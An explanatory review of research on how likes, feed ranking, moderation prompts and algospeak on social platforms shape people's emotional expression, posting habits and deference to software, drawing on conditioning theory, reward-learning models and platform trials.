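# How automated systems shape emotional expression, professional conduct and deference

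## What counts as shaping behaviour

Feeds rank what people post, chatbots answer their troubles, writing tools propose their sentences, and call-centre software grades their conversations. Research on how such systems shape behaviour asks whether repeated use changes the user. Shaping, in this broad sense, is any change in a person's behaviour that repeated use of a system causes, whether or not anyone intended it. (Psychologists also use the word more narrowly, for training an animal or a person by rewarding closer and closer attempts at some target act.)

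Marta, a hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company, posts an angry comment about a cancelled train before breakfast and gets forty likes, several times her usual number. On her way to work she tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it replies with consoling words. At her desk, an AI assistant drafts an email to a customer that is rather more effusive than anything she would write, and she sends it. After lunch, software scores her voice for warmth during a phone call. Near the end of the day, a program recommends rejecting a claim, and she accepts without opening the file.

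Shaping is a change in behaviour over time, so Marta's single day can't show it. A year later, she might post in anger more often, write to her friends in the assistant's style, and no longer open files. Researchers have studied three kinds of outcome. Emotional expression is the emotion a person shows in words, voice or face, as in the post, the confession to the chatbot and the phone call. Professional conduct is how a person does their job, as in the email, the call and the handling of the claim. Deference is accepting a system's output in place of one's own judgement, which Marta plainly did with the claim and arguably did with the email. The categories overlap, so the scored phone call counts as both emotional expression and professional conduct.

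### Felt emotion and shown emotion

Marta may have been furious about the train, or mildly annoyed and in the mood to perform, and her post would look the same. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) limits its conclusions to outrage in the text of tweets, since the study could not measure the emotion itself. It also raises the possibility that the design of social media leads people to keep expressing outrage after they have tired of feeling it. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they were at about the time they posted, then asked observers to judge the same messages. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the posters had reported. A rise in angry posts is therefore weak evidence that people are angrier.

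Much of the gap between what people feel and what they show comes from social rules. In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, the psychologist Paul Ekman recalls coining the term "display rules" while preparing for his second trip to New Guinea. He expected to find that facial expressions of emotion are universal, and he needed to explain why able anthropologists such as Margaret Mead had concluded the opposite. He proposed that cultures teach people "who can show which emotions, to whom, and when" (Ekman, 1993), and that these rules hide the expressions all people share. A display rule can require someone to suppress an expression, tone it down or exaggerate it.

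Workplaces also have display rules. According to *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*, service jobs around the world tend to require workers to show cheerfulness and hide irritation, while the norm in Western organisations is to keep even positive emotion fairly controlled. People regard employees who break these rules as unprofessional, which makes it hard to study emotional expression separately from professional conduct.

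In *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild (1983) called the effort of obeying such rules emotional labour. It means managing the emotion one shows because the job requires it, and her definition adds that the worker sells this effort for a wage. Her term for the rules, "feeling rules", is broader than Ekman's because it covers what a person ought to feel as well as what they ought to show. Hochschild sat in on flight attendants' training at Delta Airlines, where a pilot told the recruits that their smile was their biggest asset, and she interviewed attendants and bill collectors about their work. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only their expression, from deep acting, in which they use imagination to produce the feeling. Attendants practised deep acting when they acted as if the cabin were their own living room.

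Hochschild also argued that a lasting gap between what people feel and what they display causes strain, and that people close it by changing one or the other. When the job fixes the display, the feeling usually changes. If that is right, software that scores only Marta's tone of voice could in time alter how she feels about customers. But Hochschild based the principle on observation and interviews, and did not measure whether anyone's feelings moved towards what they displayed.

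### Conditioning

The forty likes are the part of Marta's day most likely to be called "conditioning". The word here means learning in which an act becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. Psychologists call this operant conditioning to distinguish it from the kind Ivan Pavlov studied, in which a signal such as a bell comes to trigger a reflex such as salivation.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the basic experiments in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957). A hungry pigeon stands in a box and pecks a plastic disc on the wall. When the experimenter wires the disc to a food tray, a peck brings a few seconds' access to grain, and a single serving is enough to raise the rate of pecking. The grain is a reinforcement, which is defined by its effect: it is a consequence that makes the act before it more frequent. Likes on Marta's posts count as reinforcement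 only if she posts more of whatever earned them, no matter how much she enjoys getting them.

Punishment is a consequence that makes an act less frequent, and Skinner warned that its results are much more complex than those of reward. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes one complication. In a typical punishment experiment, the animal still gets a reward for the act but also gets something unpleasant, such as a shock to the foot, so it has reasons both to act and to refrain.

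Few acts outside a laboratory are rewarded every time, so the schedule of reward matters. When Skinner rewarded a bird with grain for its first peck after each ten-minute interval, it paused after eating and then pecked faster and faster as the next meal came due; when he varied the interval at random, it pecked at a steady rate. He based other schedules on the number of pecks. A bird that had to peck 210 times for each serving worked fast for long stretches, much as people do on piece rates. Gambling machines vary the required count at random, which can sustain a very high rate of activity for very little net reward, or even at a loss. Commentators who compare social media to a slot machine have this schedule in mind. The comparison is loose, because a post nearly always gets some likes and only the number varies, but Björn Lindström and colleagues found in *A computational reward learning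 account of social media engagement* (2021) that posting does follow models of reward learning.

Extinction is the decline in a behaviour after its reward stops. When Skinner disconnected the food tray, the rate of pecking fell back to its original level or below. The fall is much slower after intermittent reward than after constant reward. One bird that had been fed once every 900 pecks pecked another 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours without food. Skinner also reported birds still responding in extinction tests six years after training.

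According to Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, extinction weakens a response without erasing the original learning, and the response can return when the surroundings change. Psychologists call this renewal. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* describes the usual procedure, in which an animal learns a response in one setting, undergoes extinction in a second and then goes back to the first, where the response reappears. Studies have found renewal in people as well as in rodents and pigeons.

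Generalisation is the spread of a learned response to situations that resemble the one in which it was rewarded. Norman Guttman, whose work Skinner reports, rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit in one colour, then stopped the reward and showed them other colours. They pecked most at the original, and a shift of only ten nanometres in wavelength cut the rate considerably. Animals can also keep habits separate. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster trained a single bird to peck in nine different patterns under nine different patterns of light. So the theory does not by itself predict that someone who learns to bark orders at a voice assistant will bark at colleagues. That depends on how similar the two situations seem to that person, and only measurement can show whether it happens.

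### Other causes of the same trend

Suppose that angry posts on Marta's platform double in a year. Conditioning by likes would produce that increase, but so would at least four other causes, and a graph of the total does not show which is responsible.

One form of shaping is norm learning, in which people adjust their behaviour to what they see others do, without being rewarded for it. Brady and colleagues separated it from reinforcement using a mock-up of Twitter. Participants scrolled through a feed that was either mostly outraged or entirely neutral, then repeatedly chose which of two posts to share, receiving likes after each choice. Their first choice came before any likes, so a difference between the groups at that point had to come from the feed. A drift over the later rounds showed the effect of the likes. The experiment found both effects. Norm learning can reverse quickly, but it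 doesn't always. In *Learning how to behave*, Hertz (2021) had people play a game with automated players that followed one norm and later another. Participants adapted to the change in every case except one, where a norm of actively harming others was resistant to change.

Imitation is narrower because it means copying a particular act from a particular person, such as a colleague's sign-off or a friend's insult. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) proposes that people who learn norms infer a general pattern, which they can apply to cases they have never witnessed. Imitation and norm learning are hard to distinguish in real workplaces. Hochschild thought that Delta conveyed its claim on employees' feelings mainly by example, through trainers who stayed cheerful over long hours. Recruits could copy the trainers' manner or conclude that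 cheerfulness was the norm there. They also heard that 5,000 other women wanted their job, so they worked under the threat of a penalty.

With suggestion, the system offers words or a choice, and the person accepts. Marta's effusive email required no learning. If her company gives everyone the same drafting tool, exclamation marks in its correspondence may increase the same day and fall back the day someone switches the tool off. Employees might develop a habit from this, but the increase isn't evidence that they have.

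The remaining possibility is that different people arrived and no individual changed. Isaac Waller and Ashton Anderson examined this on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2020). They grouped users by the date of their first comment in a political forum and followed each group over time. Political activity on the site became much more polarised in 2016, and a disproportionate share of the rise came from new and newly political users. Individual users rarely moved towards the partisan extremes. Waller and Anderson note that newcomers might have come in gradually through forums that were only implicitly political, in which case the count would have missed some individual change.

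Employers deliberately change the mix of people through hiring. At a Pan American interview that Hochschild watched, the recruiter tested six applicants' friendliness by asking them to get to know their neighbours while she looked over their files, and the room filled with laughter. A cabin crew is friendly partly because of training and partly because the airline hired friendly people, so comparing flight attendants with accountants would overstate the job's effect. Brady and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their observational data, since people who express more outrage may choose to follow more extreme accounts.

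### Four questions for any study

These rival explanations, together with what the pigeon experiments show about extinction and generalisation, lead to four questions:

1. Did behaviour change during use?
2. Did the system cause the change?
3. Did the change persist without the system?
4. Did it carry over to dealings with people?

To show that people's behaviour changes while they use a system, researchers have to follow the same people over time or compare them with similar people who don't use it. A rising total for the whole platform is not enough, as the Reddit case shows. Showing that the system caused the change is harder. The clearest way is a randomised trial, which assigns people to different conditions by chance so that the condition can explain a difference in outcome. Even a good trial may show only that the system as a whole had an effect. To call this effect "conditioning",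 researchers must also vary the consequence of the act, such as the number of likes, while keeping everything else the same.

Persistence is the part of a change that remains after the system has gone. It is weak evidence of mechanism, because conditioned behaviour can fade within hours or last for years depending on the reinforcement schedule that produced it. It is also hard to measure because of renewal, in which an old habit returns along with its original context. If Marta deletes the app, is calm for a month and then reinstalls it, her old habit may come back that evening, so a calm month does not prove that the habit has gone.

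Carry-over occurs when a habit learned with a system appears in dealings with people or in other settings. It is separate from persistence. Marta might be short with colleagues only during the months when she spends all day giving orders to software, or she might keep a habit for years but show it only in front of a screen. Psychologists who teach social skills have long faced the same two problems, calling persistence "maintenance" and carry-over "generalisation". *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (2026) credits Stokes and Baer (1977) with rejecting the assumption that generalisation simply happens. They listed nine strategies, starting with "Train and Hope", for promoting it.

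In one of Hochschild's interviews, a flight attendant in her first year at World Airways said that she could not relax after a long trip. She giggled, chattered and rang her friends, as if unable to release herself from "an artificially created elation". This suggests that the display outlasted the shift by some hours and carried over into her private life, but it doesn't settle whether the job shaped her behaviour. It is one person's recollection, with no record of how she behaved before she took the job, and airlines picked recruits for being talkative. She also hoped to come down from the elation more easily as she got better at the work, in which case the carry-over would have shrunk with practice.

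## How likes and warnings change what people post

Likes are the easiest of these influences to study, because a platform records both the reward and the time of the next post. A rat that gets more food from a lever presses it more often. If likes work on people the way food works on rats, users should post again sooner when likes have been arriving faster, and they should make more of the kinds of posts that got likes. Researchers have tested these two predictions separately.

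### Likes and the wait between posts

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* treats a social network as a Skinner box with one lever, the button for posting. The user decides only how long to wait before pressing it again. Posting again soon takes more effort, since the user has to find something new to photograph or say. Waiting has a cost too, because the user goes without the likes that another post would have brought. The model sets both costs against the likes received:

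δₜ = Rₜ − C/τₜ − R̄ₜ·τₜ

Rₜ is the number of likes on post t, and τₜ is the time since the previous post. C is how burdensome this user finds the effort. R̄ₜ is the user's running estimate of the average net reward from posting per unit of time. The result, δₜ, is the prediction error, which is positive when the likes exceed the two costs and negative when they fall short.

Suppose Marta's C is 40 and her average reward rate is 10 likes a day. If she waits two days between posts, she loses 20 to effort and 20 to missed likes, for a total of 40. Waiting one day would bring the total to 40 + 10 = 50, and waiting four days would bring it to 10 + 40 = 50. The total is lowest where the two losses are equal, at τ = √(C/R̄). (Setting the slope of the total, −C/τ² + R̄, to zero gives the same answer.) If her reward rate quadruples to 40 likes a day, the best wait halves to one day. Doubling the rate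 would shorten the wait by about 29%.

Marta doesn't do this sum. In the model she gropes towards the answer by varying her timing and noticing what happens. Each gap is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare, and a quantity called the policy sets its average. The Methods give the rule as:

τₜ = e^(Policyₜ − α·R̄ₜ)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The term α·R̄ₜ makes a user slightly quicker whenever rewards are running high, without any learning about timing. Once the likes are in, three further steps update the policy and the estimated reward rate:

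Δτₜ = τₜ − τₜ₋₁

Policyₜ₊₁ = Policyₜ + α·Δτₜ·δₜ

R̄ₜ₊₁ = R̄ₜ + α·δₜ

If Marta waited one day last time and two days this time, and her post got 30 likes, her prediction error is 30 − 20 − 20 = −10. Because she waited longer and the result was disappointing, Δτ·δ is negative and her policy shifts towards shorter waits. With α at 0.01, it drops by 0.1. Her estimate of the reward rate also drops, from 10 to 9.9, which slightly reduces the penalty for waiting and so favours longer waits. Users differ only in α, C and their starting policy.

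Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014. The others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people have less commercial reason to chase likes. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than assuming each person posted at a fixed pace. Gaps between posts on Instagram were roughly 18% shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low, a difference of about eight hours. On the three forums, they were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter.

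These figures are correlations, and other explanations are easy to think of. For example, someone on holiday has better pictures and also more occasions to post. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked during a 25-minute session and received likes that supposedly came from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

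Only the number of likes changed, so the effect qualifies as conditioning, at least for the timing of posts over 25 minutes. The effect was modest, though. Average likes per post differed about threefold between the two halves, and under the square-root rule, a threefold rise in the reward rate would shorten the gaps between posts by more than 40%. The session may have been too short for people to adjust fully, or the tenth like may be worth less than the first. Participants with many Instagram followers responded less to likes than the others. When the researchers grouped users of the four real platforms by their fitted numbers, one of the four resulting groups had a low learning rate and was especially insensitive to likes.

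### Likes and outrage

The timing model does not include the content of posts. Brady and colleagues studied content using the tweet histories of 7,331 people, a total of 12.7 million tweets. About half of these users had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee whom Christine Blasey Ford accused of sexual assault. The others, who were generally less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines removed by force from an overbooked flight.

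To find outrage in so much text, the researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets. A tweet counted as outrage if the writer was reacting to a perceived moral violation, felt something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. Ten annotators, five liberals and five conservatives, judged each of the first 16,000 tweets, and experts labelled the rest. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, which makes it unreliable for judging any single tweet. Its errors matter less in comparisons of one person's tweets on different days, provided the errors don't depend on likes.

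The main analysis related the number of outraged tweets a user sent each day to the number of likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. It adjusted for how much they tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback for outrage doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, users sent 2–3% more outraged tweets the next day.

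This is a relative change. The statistical model is for counts, so a coefficient of 0.03 multiplies the expected number of outraged tweets by e^0.03, or about 1.03. If Marta usually sends two outraged tweets a day, the expected number rises to between 2.04 and 2.06. At that rate, she would take about 17 to 25 days to send one extra outraged tweet. If a tenth of her tweets are outraged, the share rises from 10% to about 10.3%, not 13%.

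Whether these small increases add up matters more than the size of each one. Each increase requires another doubling of feedback. Going from 5 likes to 5,120 takes ten doublings, and if each one added 3%, outrage would rise by 34% in total. A politician whose posts go viral might see an increase like that, but Marta won't. Brady and colleagues suggest that the effect can easily scale over time, but it can't keep compounding daily, because a 3% rise every day would multiply Marta's outrage nearly 50,000-fold in a year.

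The previous day's likes also predicted outrage less strongly the longer a user had been tweeting and receiving feedback. The researchers think long-standing users had already made larger adjustments early on, so outrage would build for a while and then level off. But people who stay on Twitter for years may have cared less about likes from the start. Separating these explanations would require a study that follows users from their first post.

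Reward-learning theory predicts, more specifically, that people change their behavior when feedback differs from what they expected. To test this, the researchers compared each day's feedback on outrage with the average of the previous seven days. A user who averaged 5 likes and then got 8 had a positive prediction error of 3, while one who got 3 had a negative error of 2. Positive errors predicted more outrage the next day in both groups of users. Negative errors predicted less outrage among those who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, but had no reliable effect among those who had tweeted about United. A possible explanation is that Twitter displays likes prominently, whereas users have to notice for themselves that likes are missing. If so, likes would increase outrage more readily than their absence would reduce it. This asymmetry would be important, but the failure to replicate the effect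 of negative errors in one group is weak evidence for it.

The same data also showed norm learning. People whose Twitter contacts were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, even after adjustment for their own ideology. Likes influenced these users less, perhaps because they had already learned from their feeds what their circle approved of.

The two mock-Twitter experiments had 120 participants each, all liberals. Those who had scrolled through a mostly outraged feed chose an outraged tweet first by odds of about five to one. They learned less from likes over the next 30 choices, though they also had less left to learn. In the second experiment, participants who had seen a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and drifted towards neutrality. So people can also learn restraint from likes, if restrained posts get more of them. On a real platform, ranking software determines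 how many people see a post, which limits how many likes it can get.

The experiments are limited as evidence of conditioning. The researchers told participants to collect as many likes as possible and offered a bonus based on the total. The results show that people can work out which posts earn likes when they have a reason to, but not how hard they try when they aren't paid. Participants also chose from ready-made tweets, which is quite different from learning to write angry tweets themselves.

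### Adding habit to the model

Reward learning cannot fully explain posting, because many people post at the same pace whatever response they get. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) added habit to the explanation in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. They used 684,943 posts from 2,696 Twitter users who had volunteered their account names while filling in questionnaires on a website about happiness.

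The reward half of their model is simpler than Lindström's. The user expects a certain number of likes, R̂, and moves that expectation part of the way towards each new result:

R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ + α·(Rₜ − R̂ₜ)

On reward alone, the average gap would be C/R̂, so doubling the expected likes halves the wait. The habit half tracks past gaps and ignores likes altogether. A running value H moves towards each gap the user actually leaves, at a learning rate of its own:

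Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + α′·(τₜ − Hₜ)

A habit weight ω, between 0 and 1, then mixes the two:

Policy = ω·H + (1 − ω)·C/R̂

Suppose Marta posts daily, expects 40 likes and has a C of 40. Her friends lose interest, and her expectation falls to 10. If she responded only to reward, she would now post every four days. With a habit weight ω of 0.75, her average gap is at first 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 days. H then moves towards the longer gaps she is leaving and settles only when it also reaches four days. In this model, habit delays the response to lost likes but doesn't cancel it, unless ω is exactly 1.

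The mixed model fitted the data better than reward alone, habit alone or the model of Lindström and colleagues. Turner's team also found that users tended to post again sooner after a post that did better than the average of the ten before it. Habit by itself could not produce this pattern, and simulated users without a reward component did not show it. The effect was tiny. A difference from that average of one standard deviation (SD), based on the spread of the user's own differences, went with a change of about 0.03 SD in the gap before the next post.

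People who posted more often had higher habit weights, so the heaviest posters are not necessarily the most eager for likes. Younger people and women leaned slightly more towards reward learning, and older people and men slightly more towards habit, but the difference between men and women was significant only in a one-sided test. Neither tendency was related to wellbeing. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for habitual users, changing the interface may have more effect than changing the rewards.

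Habit would also explain why the long-standing users in Brady's data responded so little to the previous day's likes. The evidence for this is limited, because Turner's model treats all posts as alike and can't distinguish a habit of posting from a habit of posting in anger. The researchers also compared people with one another, each over a single year, rather than observing anyone become more habitual. Their results on good and bad surprises differed between their two samples, much as Brady's had. A version of the model with separate learning rates for each did better than the simpler version in the first sample and worse in the second.

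### Warnings before a post

A platform can discourage a kind of post by making it more trouble to publish. Lindström and colleagues propose adding effort for people who find posting easy, because in their model a higher effort of posting, C, lengthens the best gap between posts. Twitter tried something similar, but only for replies that its software rated as probably offensive. When a user pressed "Reply" on one, a prompt showed the text again with buttons to send, edit or delete it.

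*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised trial of this prompt with 219,052 users over six weeks in 2021. Users entered the trial when they first wrote a reply that the software flagged. Half then saw the prompt, at most twice a day, and the other half never did. All three researchers worked at the time for Twitter, which paid for the research.

Users who got prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other group, an average of 5.80 against 6.20, but as many replies overall. When prompted, users sent 69% of the flagged replies as written, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared the original and revised text in 100 cases. The right-hand column shows their results converted to shares of all flagged replies.

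| What the user did when revising | Share of revisions | Share of all flagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Removed profanity or another attack | 37% | 8% |
| Disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks | 18% | 4% |
| Abbreviated a swear word | 9% | 2% |
| Replaced one attack with another | 9% | 2% |
| Changed nothing of substance | 23% | 5% |
| Added an attack | 3% | 1% |

People softened or cancelled 17% of flagged replies, while in about 6% they changed only the spelling of the offence. But a reply counted as milder could still be offensive. In one of the invented examples that illustrate this category, the writer removes a sexual insult but keeps "What a moron". Outside annotators who read a larger sample of revised replies judged only about a third to be inoffensive.

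The prompt also affected what people wrote later. Compared with the other group, 4.3% fewer prompted users went on to write a second flagged reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 20%, which does not match its own counts.) The counts suggest that the gap widened because small reductions compounded, rather than because the prompt became more effective. At each of the first three steps, prompted users were about 4% less likely than the others to go on to another flagged reply, and at the last step the difference was less than 2%. The prompt's immediate effect weakened over time, with users cancelling 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

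Twitter called this a "broader and sustained change in user behavior". The researchers observed it for at most six weeks, while the prompts were still appearing. They did not turn the prompts off, so the trial doesn't show whether the change would last without them.

The software that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so someone who learned to disguise offensive words with asterisks from the outset might have avoided detection and been recorded as more polite. Answers to the flagged tweets from people outside the trial provide a partial check. In the prompted group, 2.9% of these answers were offensive, against 3.1% in the other group. This suggests that some of the improvement was real and affected how others responded, although the difference is small and the same software counted these answers.

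### Coded words

On TikTok the penalty is heavier and harder to predict. Software screens each video, which can lead to its removal, and many creators believe the platform also quietly limits how many people see a video. They respond with algospeak, which Klug, Steen and Yurechko define in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* as intentionally altering or substituting words in online content. Creators write "seggs" for sex, "unalive" for kill and "le$bean" for lesbian.

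In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023), 19 creators described how they adapted their posts to TikTok's moderation. One made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok took down a video in which she had spelled out the word "harassment", apparently mistaking the video for harassment, but left her videos up when she partly censored the word. A sex educator started whispering "vulva". Others added the caption "fake body" to videos of people in skimpy clothes, hoping the software would not count the videos as nudity.

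Creators learn to use algospeak partly from their own penalties, but as Skinner's successors noted, the reward for the punished act remains. Creators still want to talk about sex, race or suicide, and their audiences want to hear it. Algospeak lets them keep the audience and avoid the penalty. Some creators had also read the rules, and several had watched what other creators did, so they learned from norms and imitation too.

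People could keep avoiding a word after the reason for avoiding it has gone, because someone who always writes "seggs" never finds out whether "sex" would have been allowed. Outsiders cannot easily tell them either, since there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, according to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), an interview about research on TikTok users. People of all backgrounds in that research altered their language, and those who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. One of the 19 creators had discussed abortion rights in plain words and was surprised that others thought they needed code words.

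Interviews with people chosen because they use algospeak cannot show how common it is. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) used a larger sample, the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese-language videos that retell film plots. They came from 96 YouTube channels, most run by people who are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Creators whose videos carried embedded advertisements altered fewer words overall, but more on a few topics that had drawn explicit warnings, which seems more like calculation than habit. Zhao concludes that algospeak evades the perceived rules but also reinforces restrictive norms, because everyone who replaces a word shows others that it is off limits. The altered captions on YouTube do not prove that creators carried the practice over from Douyin, since they may have uploaded the same video to both.

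Algospeak mostly changes people's vocabulary rather than their manner. The assault educator still taught the same lessons, and viewers who know the code understand "unalive" to mean what it replaced. However, Klug and colleagues found that although algospeak protects creators from penalties, it often gets in the way of making good videos. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) considers whether it might be a register, a way of speaking that belongs to a particular setting, and examines how users combine altered words with other means of expression. None of these studies can measure how many people dropped a subject altogether, which would be a larger change in behaviour but would leave no altered spellings to find.

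Some of the vocabulary may be spreading beyond the platform. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store* describes algospeak as a creators' workaround that is now changing journalism. A newsroom that posts on TikTok has the same reason as any other user to write "unalive" there. The habit would have spread beyond the platform if its reporters began to use the word in print, where no software checks for it.

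## How feed ranking changes the emotions people see and show

On most large platforms, software sets how high each post appears in a person's feed. It usually does this by engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or stay. Critics suspect that this makes people angrier because angry posts provoke reactions, so the software shows more of them and readers begin to write the same way. For that to happen, ranking must show people angrier posts, readers must feel angrier or come to think that anger is normal on the platform, and they must then change how they write. Most studies measure one or two of these steps.

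### From predictions to an order

For each post that might appear, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to react in various ways. Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction in 2023. The current one at X, as Twitter is now called, predicts about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X has published. The list includes unwelcome reactions such as muting or reporting the author. The software multiplies each probability p by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

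Score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + w₃·p₃ + …

Posts then appear roughly in order of score, after adjustments that, for example, stop one author from filling the feed.

In the version that the guide describes, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. Suppose two posts compete for the top of Marta's feed, and only likes and replies matter:

| Post | Chance that Marta likes it | Chance that she replies | Score |
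|---|---|---|---|
| A dog shelter's photo of a puppy | 20% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
| An angry post about the railway | 8% | 5% | 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.29 |

The angry post ranks higher, although Marta is less than half as likely to like it. It ranks higher because people argue with it, and the formula, which has no term for anger, counts a furious reply as much as a friendly one. A study of 715 X users suggests that this is common. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and the ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with their values.

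Other weights lower a post's score. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* puts the August 2026 weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" at −43.2, and X has since made it more negative. At −43.2, a one-in-300 chance that Marta would tap "not interested" lowers the angry post's score by 0.144, which puts it just below the puppy post. So the formula can demote posts that people dislike, if they tap "not interested" often enough for the model to predict it.

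X has also changed how it weights replies. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts, from 5 to 20 in the published code when two users follow each other. If the puppy post had come from a friend of Marta's, it would have scored 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and narrowly won. Bier said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed.

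### What ranking puts on the screen

To find out whether real rankings favour anger, researchers need to know what people would have seen otherwise, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One was the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a shuffled order, saying how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel.

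People whose tweets the ranking picked seemed angrier to readers, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked set would seem angrier than a random tweet from the comparison set about 63 times in 100, against 50 if ranking made no difference. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers can misjudge a stranger's anger, but the differences were in the same direction when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the same tweets.

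It is less clear why anger does so well. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though reading them earned no extra pay. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment on X, found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts in general got more than other posts. Ranking might therefore promote anger partly by promoting politics, but this can't be the whole explanation if, among political tweets, the ranked ones were also angrier.

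A minority of very active users may also determine how posts are ranked for everyone else. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where participants clicked on an article and could then highlight it. People with more extreme views highlighted more. When the site gave highlights extra weight and ranked articles separately for left, centre and right users, articles chosen by the more extreme users rose in the rankings, and milder users on the same side saw and clicked them. The experiment did not measure emotion, but the same process would favour angry posts if angry people react more.

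### What readers feel

Readers in the Twitter audit felt 0.27 SD angrier after reading the tweets that the ranking had picked than after reading recent ones. This was a little over half the increase in the anger they perceived in the people who wrote the tweets. Readers also felt slightly happier, sadder and more anxious, so the ranked tweets stirred more emotion in general. They valued the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD more than the recent ones, and the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD less.

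Those ratings come from people answering questions about twenty tweets in a row, which isn't how people normally read Twitter. Piccardi and colleagues tested the same step in ordinary use. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American users of X to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week, and 1,256 finished the study. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for partisan violence. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

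Short surveys in the feed measured emotions on sliders from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by 5.05 points, and seeing more raised it by 5.13. Sadness moved by about 4 points in each direction, while calm and excitement did not change.

The near-perfect symmetry is odd because the extension pushed down an average of 85 posts a day in the first experiment but added only 11 in the second. The placement of the surveys probably explains it. In both experiments, each survey appeared just below a spot where one group had a hostile post and the other didn't, so only one group answered soon after passing such a post. The five-point effect therefore looks more like an immediate reaction to a single post than a mood that built up over a week.

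After the week ended, the researchers found no significant effect on emotion in either experiment and concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. That seems likely, but the final survey was a weak test of it. People rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, so they were recalling the experiment itself. They answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time", which could easily miss a difference of five points in a hundred. The researchers did find a change in attitude in the same survey, with feelings towards the opposing party about 2 degrees warmer or colder on a 100-degree scale.

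Longer trials have not found a lasting effect on mood either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved insults and moral outrage down the feed. Taken together, the five reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD and had no detectable effect on well-being. However, the browser extension that reordered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

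### What readers take to be normal

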